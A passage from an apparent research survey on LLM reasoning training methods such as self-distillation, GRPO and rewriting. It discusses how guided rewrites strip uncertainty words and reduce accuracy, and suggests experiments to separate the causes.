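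Other methods bring the answer check back into training. *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) describes SRPO, which uses GRPO for correct attempts and self-distillation for failed ones. Li, Xue and colleagues explain that in RLSD, the reward determines whether a token's probability rises or falls, and the guided copy determines only by how much. A "wait" in a correct attempt should then become more likely even if the guided copy would have left it out. *Teach Me After You Learn It* proposes drawing the token-level signal from other attempts instead of from a solution to the same problem.

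### Lessons for rewriting

These results suggest several changes to rewriting, although most of the supporting experiments used token-level training. The simplest is to show the policy a short solution without the expert's deliberation. When Kim and colleagues tested this, the responses kept 88 percent of the uncertainty words, and the model solved far more problems than it did unaided. But they did not fine-tune on those responses. Their token-level training with the same guidance reduced the damage but still left the DeepSeek model below its original accuracy.

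Prompting the model to express uncertainty seems less promising. Kim and colleagues told the guided model to reason from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible. This raised the number of uncertainty words in its responses from 8.8 to 31.4, still far below the 182.5 in unguided responses. Token-level training with this prompt also lowered accuracy substantially. Fine-tuning on the responses themselves would show whether the prompt produces better rewrites.

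ROSD suggests keeping the policy's own text up to its first mistake and rewriting only what follows. This would preserve the expressions of doubt and the checks in the correct part, but the rewritten part could still sound too confident, and its reasoning would still need checking.

Reinforcement learning with rewrites may do less damage than Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning, because most of the training text still comes from unguided attempts. Even so, RePO's training on finance problems reduced Qwen3-8B's mathematical ability. Excess confidence and training on a different subject could each explain part of that loss. Counting uncertainty words before and after training, with plain GRPO on the same finance problems as a control, would help distinguish these explanations.
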